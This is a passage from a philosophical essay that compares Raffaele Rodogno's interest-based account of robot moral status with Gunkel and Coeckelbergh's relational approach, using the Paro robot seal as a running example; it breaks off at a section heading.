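# Raffaele Rodogno and the relational approach of Gunkel and Coeckelbergh: two views of the moral status of robots

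## The question, the three philosophers and who has cited whom

A being has moral status, also called moral standing, if its treatment matters morally. Human beings have it, most people now grant it to many animals, and hardly anyone grants it to simple appliances. Engineers build social robots to interact with people in ways that people experience as social. These robots have led philosophers to ask which things have moral status and how anyone could tell. Raffaele Rodogno answers these questions quite differently from David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh.

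Suppose a woman with dementia in a care home has grown attached to Paro, a therapeutic robot that looks and sounds like a baby seal and moves when she strokes it. She talks to it, worries that it is cold and asks for it at night. An irritated care worker then throws it against a wall, leaving her frightened and upset. The worker has plainly wronged the woman, but has the worker also wronged the robot?

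The care worker is a moral agent, someone who can act rightly or wrongly and whom others can hold responsible. A moral patient is a being to which moral agents can owe something. Most adults are both, but a being can be a patient without being an agent. The woman may have lost much of her responsibility for what she does, yet others owe her no less because of it. The question is whether the seal is a moral patient.

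People seem to distinguish the two roles without the help of philosophy. The Sentience Institute, a research organization that studies how societies widen their moral concern, summarizes a 2018 experiment by Akechi and colleagues with 33 autistic and 45 non-autistic participants. Both groups credited robots with more agency than dogs or human infants, and with about as much capacity for experience as rocks. Blame rose with perceived agency, and moral consideration rose with perceived experience. On those ratings a robot is a better candidate for blame than for concern, though the ratings only measure what people ascribe to robots, which may be wrong.

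A being with interests has a stake in how things go for it, so events can make it better or worse off. The woman has an interest in company and in not being frightened. Paro needs a charged battery to run, but it doesn't follow that a flat battery is bad *for* Paro, any more than an empty tank is bad for a car. DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, understands moral status in terms of obligations that agents owe for the being's own sake, and links it to interests. If nothing is good or bad for Paro, it is hard to say what acting for its sake would mean.

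Many reasons to leave the seal alone don't concern its own sake. The woman loves it, the care home paid for it, and the care worker's character matters too. According to the Sentience Institute's summary, Robert Sparrow argues that cruel treatment of a robot gives us reason to criticize the person even if it doesn't affect how that person later treats people or animals. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) reports that the robotics researcher Christoph Bartneck, who has run experiments on robot abuse, told an interviewer that the concern was mainly with how such behavior "reflects… on us". Reasons like these give the seal derivative (or indirect) moral status, a claim to good treatment that rests on someone else's interests, character or values.

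We can isolate the dispute by removing those reasons. Suppose the woman has died, nobody else cares about the seal, and the home has thrown it out. A stranger finds it in a skip and smashes it. Neither the woman's distress nor the home's ownership of the seal now counts against smashing it. Sparrow's point about character might still apply, but it concerns the stranger's character. If the stranger still owes the seal anything, then the seal is a moral patient in its own right.

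### Two ways to go about answering

On the properties approach, a being's moral status depends on its features. To find out whether the care worker wronged the seal, we determine which features matter, such as sentience or having interests, and then whether the seal has them. The woman's attachment is evidence at most, and poor evidence, because people readily see minds where there are none. For that reason, anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human, is a key notion in Nyholm and colleagues' (2023) discussion of social robots in *Social Robots and Society*. Rodogno's view is a version of the properties approach, and the feature he asks for is an interest that is intelligible from a human point of view.

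On the relational approach, moral status arises in relations, and nobody can determine it beforehand from a being's properties. Inquiry starts from how the woman, the staff and the visitors live with the seal, how they speak of it and how it appears to them. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2026) contrast this with frameworks that rely on "rationality, sentience, and species membership". They object that such criteria tend to exclude animals, marginalized human groups, and robots and other artificial systems. This is a little broad, because Peter Singer, whom they cite at this point, used sentience to argue for including animals in the moral community and criticized species membership as a criterion. The objection about exclusion therefore has to be made separately for each property, including the one Rodogno relies on.

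Coeckelbergh (2014) opens "The Moral Standing of Machines" by asking whether intelligent robots are "mere machines" or belong with the "slaves, foreigners, women, and animals" whom people once left out of moral consideration. Much of the relational approach's appeal comes from this history of people being confidently wrong about who counts. But the history doesn't decide between the two approaches, because someone who bases moral status on properties can say that earlier generations misjudged what slaves and women were like, or picked a property such as sex or race that never mattered.

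The two approaches disagree most about ascription, which is treating something as having moral status. The woman treats the seal as a being to which she owes care. A defender of properties can say that she is mistaken. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh doubt that there is a prior fact about the seal that could show whether she is right.

People can also be attached to a robot without ascribing moral standing to it. In 2003 Friedman and colleagues studied what people wrote in online forums about AIBO, a robot dog. Harris notes that only 12 percent of the members affirmed that AIBO had moral standing. Someone who starts from how people relate to robots therefore can't assume that people who enjoy a robot's company also believe they owe it anything.

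### The three philosophers

Rodogno, who works at Aarhus University in Denmark, has approached robots largely through the emotions. In *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, Rodogno (2016) examines people's apparently genuine feelings for robot pets that do not seem to deserve them. His argument about moral status appears in "Robots and the Limits of Morality", a chapter in the collection *Social Robots*, and covers moral agents as well as moral patients.

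Gunkel is a communication scholar and philosopher at Northern Illinois University. He published his first article on what he calls the machine question in 2006 and a book, *The Machine Question*, in 2012. According to Harris, Gunkel's *Robot Rights* (2018) was the first book devoted solely to that topic. Harris also traces how heavily Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher who held that ethics begins in the encounter with another's face.

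Coeckelbergh seems to have been the first to use the label "social-relational" for the approach, in a 2010 paper on robot rights. He and Gunkel developed it in tandem, but Coeckelbergh has criticized Gunkel's version, so a claim by one is not necessarily the view of both. According to the Sentience Institute's summaries, Coeckelbergh found several contradictions in *The Machine Question* in a 2013 review, among them that Gunkel never explains the claim that machines have a face. Coeckelbergh returned to Gunkel's use of Levinas in the 2014 paper.

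### Who has cited whom

The early relational texts were already in print when Rodogno wrote about robots. His robot-pet article appeared online in 2015. Crossref, a registry where publishers deposit citation data, lists 40 references for it, none of them to Gunkel or Coeckelbergh. I think this is less significant than it sounds, because the article is about people who love robot pets and whether their feelings are a fault.

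The print version came out in December 2016 in *Ethics and Social Robots*, a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Rodogno wrote the issue's editorial, and in it he does cite Coeckelbergh's 2014 paper, so he knew at least one central relational text by the end of 2016.

The chapter on the limits of morality dates from the same year, although the Sentience Institute's table puts it in 2017. It is the most likely place to find a direct answer to the relational approach. The institute mentions criticism of "previous contributions" in its summary but doesn't say whose, and the publisher names no opponent in the abstract. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are obvious candidates, but neither summary shows whether they are the targets.

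All three also had a good opportunity to meet in 2016, when Rodogno's university, Aarhus, hosted the Robophilosophy conference and Gunkel and Coeckelbergh gave plenary talks on moral status. In *Other Problems*, Gunkel asked how we divide the world into others who count and mere objects. In *Is It Wrong to Kick a Robot?*, Coeckelbergh began with what well-known normative theories imply about robot abuse, then questioned that way of posing the problem. Gunkel remarked in 2018 that most of the work at the conference concerned what robots do rather than what anyone owes to them, which is the question Rodogno's chapter takes up.

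No reply to Rodogno by Gunkel or Coeckelbergh has turned up, but one may exist. The check covers Rodogno's references in the robot-pet article and the editorial. It does not cover the reference lists of Gunkel's "The other question" (2018) and *Robot Rights*, Coeckelbergh's later papers, or the joint chapter of 2026, any of which could contain a reply or a passing citation. It also does not cover the references in a later paper on emotions and social robots, Seibt and Rodogno (2019), in *Understanding Emotions and Their Significance through Social Robots, and Vice Versa*.

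Other philosophers have cited both sides in the same article. In a 2018 article in *AI and Society*, John-Stewart Gordon argues that robots should have full moral rights once they can reason and make moral decisions at a level comparable to human beings. In the introduction, where he discusses whether ethical machines are possible, Gordon quotes Rodogno's prediction that robots will meet the conditions for moral agency and patienthood only when they are emotive creatures with humanly recognizable interests.

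Gordon's article mentions Gunkel later, in a discussion of personhood. Gordon calls *The Machine Question* excellent but objects that Gunkel wants to take apart the distinction between agents and patients while still using both words. Gordon suggests "moral being" as a possible umbrella term. The objection is fair, but it concerns vocabulary and does not affect Rodogno's condition. Gordon does not use either philosopher's view to test the other's in that discussion.

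Simon Balle comes closer to setting out the disagreement in an article that *AI and Society* published online in 2021. Balle lists Rodogno among those who base moral patienthood on having interests, and presents Gunkel and Coeckelbergh as dissatisfied with that kind of reasoning. Balle shares some of their dissatisfaction and builds an alternative from the work of the Danish thinker K. E. Løgstrup. Balle also approvingly cites the 2019 paper by Seibt and Rodogno for the point that philosophers cannot bypass the emotional and preconscious side of social life. Balle thus cites Rodogno on both sides of the argument, which is a reason not to describe Rodogno as someone who thinks feelings toward robots are irrelevant.

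Such limited contact is common in the field. In a history published by the Sentience Institute, Harris found that researchers on AI rights "often seemed to be unaware" of colleagues with overlapping interests. For example, Johnny Søraker proposed "A Relational Theory of Moral Status" in 2006, and Coeckelbergh published related ideas in 2009 and 2010. Both were in the philosophy department at the University of Twente during this period, but neither cited the other in those papers. Harris suspects that at least one had influenced the other anyway, so a missing citation is weak evidence that a researcher didn't know about another's work, and even weaker evidence that they were indifferent to it.

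Harris also searched 270 publications on the moral consideration of artificial entities for authors' names. Gunkel's appeared in 73 and Coeckelbergh's in 65. Nobody checked the hits by hand, so the numbers are rough, but they suggest that a newcomer to the subject would probably have come across the relational approach by the time of the search. Defenders of the properties view have also criticized it directly. For example, according to the Sentience Institute's summary, Kestutis Mosakas argued in 2020 that phenomenal consciousness is necessary for moral status and criticized both Gunkel and Coeckelbergh by name. But the exchange between Rodogno and these two has to be pieced together from what each of the three wrote for other purposes.

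## Rodogno's argument that moral status requires recognizable interests

Rodogno's side of that exchange rests mainly on "Robots and the Limits of Morality", which asks whether people can coherently think of robots as moral agents or as moral patients. His answer is that they can't yet. The limits in the title are limits on human morality, and Rodogno finds their source in human biology and psychology. The chapter's abstract and the passages that other philosophers quote from it give this argument:

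1. Human biology and psychology constrain what can count as a moral norm.
2. They exclude from non-derivative moral concern anything that cannot have humanly recognizable interests.
3. They exclude from moral agency anything that cannot feel a certain range of emotions.
4. Present-day robots have no such interests and feel no such emotions.
5. So present-day robots are neither moral patients nor moral agents.
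6. Robots that met both conditions would be so similar to people that deciding to make them would be almost as serious as deciding to bring human beings into the world.

In the abstract, Rodogno asserts that the limit on norms leads to the limit on patients but doesn't say why. At least two explanations are possible. Suppose things go well for a machine whenever the digits in its memory read the same backward as forward, and badly otherwise. No human being can see why that would matter to anything. Rodogno may mean that we couldn't find out about such an interest, in which case people might wrong the machine without ever knowing. But his claim is about what can count as a moral norm, which suggests the stronger view that an interest no human can make sense of can't give rise to a norm at all. On that view, someone who scrambles the machine's memory makes it worse off but doesn't wrong it.

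The stronger view is harder to accept. A critic could object that we can have obligations to things we don't understand. The weaker view is plausible, but it only justifies being unsure about strange machines, not excluding them from moral concern. Since Rodogno does exclude things, he seems to need the stronger view.

On either reading, a being can meet this condition for moral status even if people fail to notice its interests, as long as human beings could understand them. A slave owner who ignored an enslaved man's interest in freedom could understand that interest, because he had the same one himself.

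Rodogno's argument applies to present-day robots, and he allows that later ones might meet both conditions. They would then be emotive creatures, with feelings and interests that we could understand. This is presumably why he compares making one to bringing a human being into the world, since the maker would be responsible for the existence of someone who could fare badly. A care home that ordered such a robot seal would take on responsibilities like those of an adoptive parent.

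The comparison with having a child holds only if someone decides to create a sentient robot. DeGrazia points out that the advances that make robots better at chores, surgery or companionship might eventually also make them sentient, and that this would raise concerns about exploitation and even slavery. In that case, no one might ever make the decision that Rodogno considers so serious.

The argument excludes only non-derivative reasons, so derivative reasons can still give the care worker a strict duty not to throw the seal. One way to tell such a duty from one owed to the seal itself is to ask who can cancel it. If the care worker owes the duty to the woman, she can permit the worker to take the seal apart, and doing so is then not wrong. If the worker owed it to the seal, the woman's permission wouldn't be enough. Having recognizable interests doesn't settle how much a being matters. DeGrazia,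 for instance, thinks that a being can have substantial moral status without having rights.

### Why agents need emotions

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) quotes and rejects Rodogno's case for the condition on agents. Rodogno is a neo-sentimentalist, who explains moral concepts through the emotions that it is fitting to feel. On a typical version of the view, to judge that the care worker acted wrongly is to judge that anger at the worker, or guilt felt by the worker, would be fitting. Rodogno concludes that we can use the concept *morally wrong* correctly only if we "master the normative attribution of certain emotions".

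He supports this with an analogy to the concept *red*. A blind person carries a device that identifies the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can make most of the inferences about color that sighted people make, but she can't grasp the connections between colors and states such as calm or tiredness, because those depend on what the colors look like. Similarly, a robot without moral emotions might sort acts into right and wrong quite reliably while missing part of what the words mean.

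Semler replies that the blind person has the concept of red even if she can't make some inferences about it. But she may be able to make them, since she can learn that blue makes people calm, study the neural mechanism behind this, or work out that red might suggest anger because of its association with fire and blood. Semler also appeals to the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences. It would use moral concepts just as people do.

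The zombie example is little evidence about what engineers could build. But the point about the blind person seems right. Someone can miss part of a concept and still have it, and Rodogno needs to show that moral agency depends on the part a robot would miss. For example, people might need feeling to see that a new kind of act is wrong when no rule covers it. Semler would answer that reasoning can do this too, and the question is hard to settle by reflection alone.

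If Semler is right, a machine that feels nothing could be responsible for what it does, but it might still lack any interest that would make it a moral patient. Semler's argument therefore does not show that the robot seal has moral status.

### What Rodogno counts as an interest

Rodogno (2010) argues in *Sentientism, Wellbeing, and Environmentalism* that creatures that aren't sentient also have interests, and that these interests give them moral standing, whereas many philosophers tie interests to feeling. He seeks a position between sentientism, on which only beings that can feel count morally, and the holism of some environmentalists, who give ecosystems and species moral standing of their own. He holds that a species' interests are determined by its members' interests and go better when those do, and that the species is not a direct object of moral concern. By the same reasoning, a fleet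 of robots couldn't have moral standing if none of its robots did.

DeGrazia disagrees about creatures without feeling. He argues that a plant has no interests because it can't care what happens to it, and that it needs water only relative to some goal, as a car needs oil. He therefore considers sentience both necessary and sufficient for moral status, but sentience need not involve bodily sensation. A robot that felt no pain but was frustrated at getting a child to school late would have moral status.

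DeGrazia can say that the robot seal Paro has no interests because it feels nothing. Rodogno can't give that answer if he still held his 2010 view in 2016. A drought is bad for an oak, and people easily understand why, so an oak seems to have a humanly recognizable interest without feeling anything. He would then need some other difference between the oak and Paro. The most likely difference is that an oak grows and maintains itself, whereas Paro's parts work toward ends that its designers chose.

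That would exclude Paro, but perhaps not a future robot that repaired itself, found its own power and avoided damage, all without any feelings. Such a robot wouldn't be an emotive creature, but Rodogno requires emotion of moral agents, not of moral patients. So either some unfeeling robots could be moral patients on his account, or by 2016 he had a stricter standard for what counts as an interest than he had in 2010. The first possibility makes his view more generous to robots than its reputation suggests, and weakens the claim that making a moral patient would be nearly as serious as making a person. The second would bring his view close to DeGrazia's.

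### Affection for a robot pet

Rodogno's other work on robots concerns the people who love them. Sparrow argued in 2002 that robot pets benefit lonely old people mostly by getting them to mistake a machine for a real animal, and that this requires a deplorable kind of sentimentality, in which people misrepresent the world to indulge certain feelings. Sparrow thinks such sentimentality violates a weak duty to ourselves to see the world accurately.

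In his article on robot pets, Rodogno rejects the charge in two stages. He denies that these relationships involve sentimentality, and then argues that even if they did, they would lack the features that make sentimentality bad. The denial draws on a puzzle that philosophers of art call the paradox of fiction. Kusano (草野, 2022), in *ソーシャルロボット倫理へのフィクション論的アプローチ*, a Japanese article that applies the philosophy of fiction to social robots, sets out the puzzle as three claims. Each looks true, but they can't all be:

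- Readers and viewers feel emotions toward fictional characters.
- To feel an emotion toward something, a person must believe that it exists.
- Readers and viewers don't believe that fictional characters exist.

People weep over Anna Karenina while knowing that she never existed. According to Kusano, Rodogno explains this by giving up the claim that emotion requires belief. He argues that people can have genuine emotions in a "non-serious cognitive mode", in which the emotion is cut off from their other beliefs, so they pity Anna but don't try to get her help. A person can likewise be fond of Paro while knowing that it is a machine, and she isn't being sentimental, because she misrepresents nothing. Rodogno adds that even if such emotions are irrational, we don't hold that against people who cry over novels, so we have no reason to hold it against people who are fond of robots.

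Kusano identifies several weak points in the analogy. Paro exists, unlike Anna, so the puzzle has to be that people feel trust or gratitude toward a robot without believing that it has a mind. A more serious problem is that a page or a screen separates a story from the rest of life, while a robot moves around in the same room as its user. She may not think of it as fiction at all, and then nothing prompts her to correct a mistaken response.

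Kusano also describes an experiment by Ono and Sakamoto in which a robot joined a conversation between two people and agreed or disagreed with them. When it treated them unequally, some participants scolded it, and some came away with a worse impression of each other. Even if they were in a non-serious mode, their dealings with the robot still affected how they got on with each other.

The woman with dementia is a harder case for Rodogno than the reader of novels. When she worries that the seal is cold, she may believe that it is alive, and then the comparison with fiction doesn't apply to her. But Sparrow's charge doesn't fit her well either, because her false belief comes from her illness and she isn't misrepresenting the seal in order to enjoy a feeling. If anyone is at fault, it is the staff who encourage the belief, and even that is arguable if the seal comforts her.

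In another paper, which focuses on elderly people and robots such as Paro, Rodogno grants that some people who love robot pets may be sentimental. He argues that sentimentality is only sometimes vicious, and that when it is, something besides the sentimentality makes it so.

Rodogno's remaining worry is that widespread use of what he calls "ersatz companionship technology" could make people lose "valuable, self-defining forms of life". He may have in mind something like visiting an aging parent. Children who sit with their mother in the evening keep her company, and they are also being a certain kind of family. If a robot took over, her evenings might go just as well, but the children would still have lost that way of being a family. This worry is a reason to be careful about how many robots we use for company, but it doesn't give us a reason to be kind to them.

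Rodogno can therefore take the woman's attachment seriously without concluding that anyone owes the seal anything. Nobody thinks that real tears for Anna Karenina create duties to her. For a neo-sentimentalist, wrongness depends on whether guilt and anger are fitting, not on whether someone feels them. A visitor who kicks Paro and feels guilty has therefore not necessarily wronged it. Guilt toward Paro would be fitting only if a person could wrong Paro, and on Rodogno's account that requires Paro to have an interest. This way of reconciling his neo-sentimentalism with his view of Paro is an inference from his chapter and article, but it fits both.

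Others have since defended a similar combination of views. Sweeney (2021), in *A fictional dualism model of social robots*, accepts that robots are tools and that our emotional reactions to them can make them more useful, but denies that these reactions are a direct sign that robots deserve moral consideration or rights.

In 2019 Seibt and Rodogno introduced an issue of the journal *Techné* on social robots, emotions and social cognition. As their title indicates, they are interested in what we can learn about emotions from robots and about robots from emotions. The papers they cite from the issue cover topics including love, dignity in robotic care and robots that nudge people toward moral improvement. We can learn about human social life from a person's response to Paro whether or not Paro has an inner life.

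## Gunkel's and Coeckelbergh's case for starting from relations

Rodogno thinks the woman's fondness for Paro is evidence about her, but not about the seal's moral status. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel think moral status arises through interactions like hers, though they reach that view by different arguments.

### Coeckelbergh in 2010: features as they appear

Coeckelbergh's 2010 paper on robot rights starts from a practical difficulty. Robots were moving into homes and hospitals, but none was conscious or sentient, so the usual arguments for moral consideration gave little guidance on how to treat them. He wanted an argument that could apply to robots people already had. In his view, rights are only the strongest form of moral consideration, so people might owe a robot something even if it has no rights.

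Coeckelbergh first looks at deontological and utilitarian theories, which philosophers had already applied to animals. Deontologists hold that some duties and rights apply whatever the consequences. One of them, Tom Regan, argues that animals have rights if they have wants, beliefs and a welfare that matters to them. Utilitarians aim for the best balance of happiness over suffering, so Peter Singer holds that every being that can suffer counts morally. Both philosophers pick a feature and then look for it in the animal. Coeckelbergh objects that people disagree about which feature matters, and that even if they agreed, they couldn't directly observe a feature like consciousness in a robot. He also raises a problem familiar from animal ethics, that some human beings lack whichever feature a philosopher picks, at least for a time. A newborn can't reason and a sleeper may not be conscious, but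 people don't usually think they count for less.

Coeckelbergh objects to virtue ethics too, though it seems to avoid all this because we can use it to judge the care worker's cruelty without looking inside the seal. He argues that the theory leaves open which things we should be compassionate toward, and that its defenders would probably appeal to the things' features to decide. They also rely on an account of human nature, such as Aristotle's view that humans are rational and political animals, so the theory still depends on properties, in this case ours. And it seems to give the wrong kind of reason for treating robots well. If kindness to a robot matters because it makes me a better person, treating one robot pet well might be enough, whatever happens to the others.

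The point about human nature is the weakest of these. We know far more about human nature than about the inner life of a robot, so a theory that relied only on human features would avoid most of the doubt that Coeckelbergh raises against Regan and Singer. His objection about the wrong kind of reason seems stronger because it doesn't depend on that doubt.

His own proposal still relies on the robot's features, but it considers how they appear to us in a particular relation and social setting, so we no longer have to establish what the robot is really like. He takes this approach from phenomenology, the philosophical tradition that studies things as people experience them, and he concludes that moral significance lies neither in the robot alone nor in the user's mind alone. The woman experiences Paro as a creature that responds to her. On this view her experience has moral weight, even after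 an engineer explains the sensors under the fur.

On the relational view, it makes no sense to ask about the rights of robots in general. A companion robot and a welding robot might be equally intelligent and still deserve different treatment, because people live with them differently. Similarly, Coeckelbergh would compare how people relate to pigs in meat production with how they relate to pets, instead of first asking what kind of animal a pig is. The view also implies that no one can list our obligations to a robot before looking at our relation to it. Coeckelbergh tries out the term "soft rights" for robots that take part in social life, but worries that the term makes the ordinary theory of rights look like the standard.

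He also allows that opponents of robot rights could use his approach, as long as they too argue from relations. So the approach doesn't by itself favor robots. If everyone in the care home treated Paro as a mere object, the approach would give them little reason to stop.

### Coeckelbergh in 2014: what makes ascription possible

In *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), Coeckelbergh changed the question of moral status by asking what has to be in place before a thing can appear to people as having it. The conditions he gives include language, social life, the body, technology, religion and history. In *Mark Coeckelbergh*, a review of the book, Gunkel (2013) calls its method "transcendental" in Kant's sense, meaning that it examines what makes something possible.

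In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (online 2013, print 2014), Coeckelbergh argues that talk of relations isn't enough. Philosophers could turn relations into a new dogma, listing a robot's relations where they used to list its properties, and they could be just as wrong about them. He therefore examines the relation between the person who ascribes status and the thing that receives it.

Coeckelbergh also wanted to explain a gap between what people think about robots and how they treat them. Owners of robot pets know that the pet is a machine, yet they stroke it, talk to it as they would to a baby and take care not to drop it. Someone who bases moral status on properties can call this behavior a mistake, but Coeckelbergh thinks that doing so doesn't help us understand it.

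His explanation is that our language and our "form of life", Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for the shared practices in which words have their meaning, limit how a robot can appear to us. People already have words for Paro before anyone asks about its moral standing. "The device" and "he" suggest different treatment, and neither is neutral. Other people in the home may encourage the woman's attachment or frown on it. Modern Western culture has also separated human minds from machines since Descartes. She may cuddle the seal because of how it appears to her, and call it a machine because she learned that word from her culture.

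This version relies less on doubt. The philosopher Steve Torrance had pointed out that worrying whether we can ever be certain of another being's inner states is a habit inherited from Descartes, and Coeckelbergh accepts this. He says that people who live with a robot already have practical knowledge of it, much of which they can't put into words, and that philosophers should talk to them.

If an elderly person is strongly attached to Paro, the robot seal, Coeckelbergh thinks we should discuss the attachment rather than the robot's moral standing. This is sensible advice for a care home. The staff could ask whether the attachment does her good, how they should talk about the seal in front of her, and what to do when it breaks. But answering these questions doesn't settle whether a stranger wrongs an abandoned seal by smashing it. Coeckelbergh would probably reply that this question leaves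 out everything that could help us answer it.

He makes no claim about the moral status of robots in this paper. He thinks some ways of seeing a robot are better than others, but that we have to judge them case by case. He doubts that robots will ever confront us as other people do, and he considers the treatment of animals more urgent. He also doubts that philosophers can do much to change who counts morally, since that depends on how whole societies live and talk.

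### Gunkel's four combinations

Gunkel's 2018 article "The other question" asks whether robots can and should have rights. Gunkel (2019), in *The Other Question*, a set of lecture slides with the same title, separates the two verbs. "Can" asks what robots are and whether they are capable of having rights. "Should" asks how people ought to treat them. The answers combine in four ways, and Gunkel finds problems with all of them:

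- **Robots can't have rights and shouldn't.** Deborah Johnson argues that computer systems will always be products of human behavior and decisions, however independently they operate. This keeps a clear line between people and tools. Gunkel objects that studies of how people interact with robots don't support it.
- **Robots can have rights, now or soon, and should.** Ben Goertzel wrote in 2002 that the morality of AI systems would become a highly significant issue once they matched human intelligence. On this view we wait until robots have the relevant capacity and then grant them rights. Gunkel says that this only postpones the decision, and that it derives what ought to be from what is.
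- **Robots can have rights but shouldn't.** Joanna Bryson argues that society could define robots as moral patients, and might even manage to build some that meet current requirements, but that this wouldn't make it desirable. Gunkel thinks this amounts to telling people to abstain from robot companions. He also fears that it would legitimize a new kind of slavery.
- **Robots can't have rights but should.** Kate Darling accepts that robots are nowhere near as complex as animals, but observes that people respond to social robots somewhat as they do to animals. Gunkel likes that this works with people's intuitions. But he thinks it makes morality capricious and human-centered, because we would protect robots on account of how they make us feel.

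The complaint about "is" and "ought" comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who noticed that writers on morality go from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Gunkel uses this first to keep his two questions apart, and then to object to waiting for robots to acquire the right capacity. He could also have used it against Johnson's side, since going from "robots can't have rights" to "robots shouldn't have rights" is the same kind of step.

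Gunkel's objection to Darling is important because readers could easily think he agrees with her. He rejects our distress at seeing Paro hurt as a reason to protect it. His objection also nearly applies to Coeckelbergh's 2010 argument that robots deserve some consideration because of how they appear to us, even though they lack the usual properties. Coeckelbergh could reply that appearances aren't capricious, because they are shaped by language and social life, which no individual controls. That seems right, but it doesn't answer the charge of being human-centered, since they are still appearances to us.

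### Levinas and the face

Gunkel's alternative comes from Levinas, who reversed the usual order of ethics. In most theories, we first establish what a being is and then work out how to treat it. For Levinas, another person confronts me and demands a response before I know who or what is there. He uses the word "face" for this encounter, not for literal eyes and a mouth, and describes it as the "first revelation of the Other" (quoted in Mersch, *Countenance—Mask—Avatar*).

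Suppose a nurse on the night shift hears a cry from the woman's room. She ought to go and look before she knows whether it came from the woman, the television or Paro. Similarly, Gunkel says that in ethics generally we are first obliged to respond and can determine only afterward whether we responded to a "who" or a "what".

The example also suggests a difficulty, because if the nurse finds that the noise came from the television, she turns it off and owes it nothing. Finding out what made the noise seems to have settled the matter. Gunkel would presumably say that someone who calls it "only a television" has already decided who counts. That is plausible when people say "only a pig", but less plausible when they say it of a television.

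Levinas thought only of human beings, so Gunkel describes his own use of him as "Levinas against Levinas". In *The Machine Question*, Gunkel suggests that anything, including a machine, might take on a face. According to a review published by LSE, the key question in *Robot Rights* is how something comes to appear before me and how I decide to respond to it, rather than whether robots can or should have rights.

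Gunkel asks how to decide who or what counts morally. He does not assert that today's robots have rights. In an interview with Aurora, he said he calls the issue the machine *question* because he doesn't have a definitive answer.

Gunkel (2013) seems to contradict this in *A Vindication of the Rights of Machines*, where he answers the machine question "in the affirmative" and argues that we can no longer legitimately exclude machines from moral consideration. But he argues that the tests for moral consideration fail, not that any machine passes them. Philosophers tie moral agency to being a person and personhood to consciousness, but they can't agree on what consciousness is or prove that anyone else has it. Testing whether a being can suffer presents a similar problem, since Descartes already imagined a machine that cries out as if in pain. If the argument works, nobody has good grounds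 for excluding machines, which is a weaker claim than saying that they should be included.

### The dispute over a machine's face

In *David J. Gunkel*, a review of *The Machine Question*, Coeckelbergh (2012) complains that Gunkel "never really explains" what it means for a machine to have a face. He understands that Gunkel won't give criteria because a list of conditions for having a face would be another properties approach, so he asks for descriptions instead. He wants to know whether Gunkel is thinking of computers, current robots or machines that don't exist yet, and who has met one and what it was like. Levinas wrote in response to the Second World War, and people who argue about animals have usually lived among them, but few people have any experience of intelligent robots.

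Coeckelbergh also asks how a machine could be vulnerable and what violence anyone could do to it. He suggests that a machine's face can appear only if we see that vulnerability. This is a surprising condition for a relational philosopher, because a vulnerable being can end up worse off, which is very close to having an interest. Coeckelbergh can reply that the vulnerability only has to appear to us. But if the woman says that Paro looks vulnerable, it is natural to ask, as Rodogno does, what could go badly for it.

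They also disagree about how much control people have over moral status. Gunkel writes that we alone are responsible for deciding who belongs to the moral "we". Coeckelbergh thinks this conflicts with Gunkel's complaint that human beings set the entry requirements and then appoint themselves as judges. For Coeckelbergh, moral status grows out of language, habits and technology that nobody fully controls. In the 2014 paper he says it "can neither be declared nor decided". He adds that Levinas's picture of one individual facing another is too narrow, because culture affects whether we see something as an other at all.

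Gunkel does not seem to have replied directly to the objection about the face. His review of *Growing Moral Relations* came out at the end of February 2013, almost four months after Coeckelbergh's review, and doesn't mention it. He praises the book and criticizes only Coeckelbergh's omission of Levinas. Gunkel could reply that any explanation of the face would turn it into a criterion, but Coeckelbergh had allowed for that answer by asking only for descriptions, so his objection stands. Toivakainen, in *Machines and the face of ethics*, also starts from Levinas and argues that Gunkel distorts our relation to artifacts.

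### The work on animals

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel worked together despite the dispute. In *Facing Animals* (2014), they criticize assumptions that Singer and Regan share even though their views differ. They propose asking under what conditions a being becomes a moral subject, instead of what properties an animal has.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2016) give an example in *Response to “The Problem of the Question About Animal Ethics”*, their reply to the philosopher Michal Piekarski. People name a dog, which brings it closer to them, but they don't name the pig, and so it becomes raw material. They also reject Piekarski's suggestion that I should care for others because I want to be a better person. On their view, the demand to care comes from the other being before I wish to improve myself, so that wish can't explain it. Coeckelbergh had made a similar complaint about virtue ethics in 2010, but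 here he and Gunkel put it in Levinas's terms.

The example is persuasive partly because almost everyone believes that pigs can suffer. Not naming a pig makes it easier to ignore its suffering. It is less clear what people ignore when they don't name a robot.

### The restatement for sociologists

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh restate their approach in the chapter for sociologists that appeared online in January 2026. They argue that we first treat a being as mattering and then credit it with properties that justify the way we treat it. They call properties "the outcome and not the starting point", and say philosophers have the order backward when they suppose that we discover a being's properties and then decide to respect it. On this account, the woman thinks Paro feels the cold because she already looks after it.

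This is partly a psychological claim that researchers could test. The 2018 experiment by Akechi and colleagues doesn't settle it, because we would expect moral consideration to rise with perceived experience whichever came first. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh call for more empirical studies of how people construct moral status.

The approach has become more ambitious since 2010, when Coeckelbergh offered a "rough outline" of it and listed questions he couldn't answer, including whether it required abandoning existing ethical theories or only revising them. The chapter presents a framework for robots, animals and ecosystems, and suggests applying it to climate change. Gunkel now says that robots' moral and legal standing should depend on the roles they play in society, and a care home can find out what role Paro plays there much more easily than whether Paro has a face.

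Coeckelbergh's view of language has changed too. In 2014 he denied that anyone could declare moral standing. Since 2023 he has argued that declaring moral status helps to create it, much as a registrar's words help to create a marriage. The two claims may be compatible, because a declaration works only if a community's practices support it. He also says moral status created this way becomes a social fact, which no individual can change at will. Even so, he has moved closer to Gunkel, and in their joint chapter the two write freely of how "we decide" to respond to others.

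Another passage in the chapter is harder to reconcile with the 2014 paper because it ties moral status to "objectively observable, extrinsic social relationships". That may suit sociologists, who need something to observe, but Coeckelbergh had warned against treating relations as facts that an observer could simply record. The two authors still answer critics with his older idea of properties as they appear to us. They describe their remaining differences as a matter of theoretical angle and emphasis, and they don't return to what it would mean for a machine to have a face.

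## Where the two views part and how the arguments fare

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer several critics in their joint chapter, but Rodogno isn't among them, and their references include nothing by him. We therefore have to infer much of what each side would say to the other.

### Doubt about inner states

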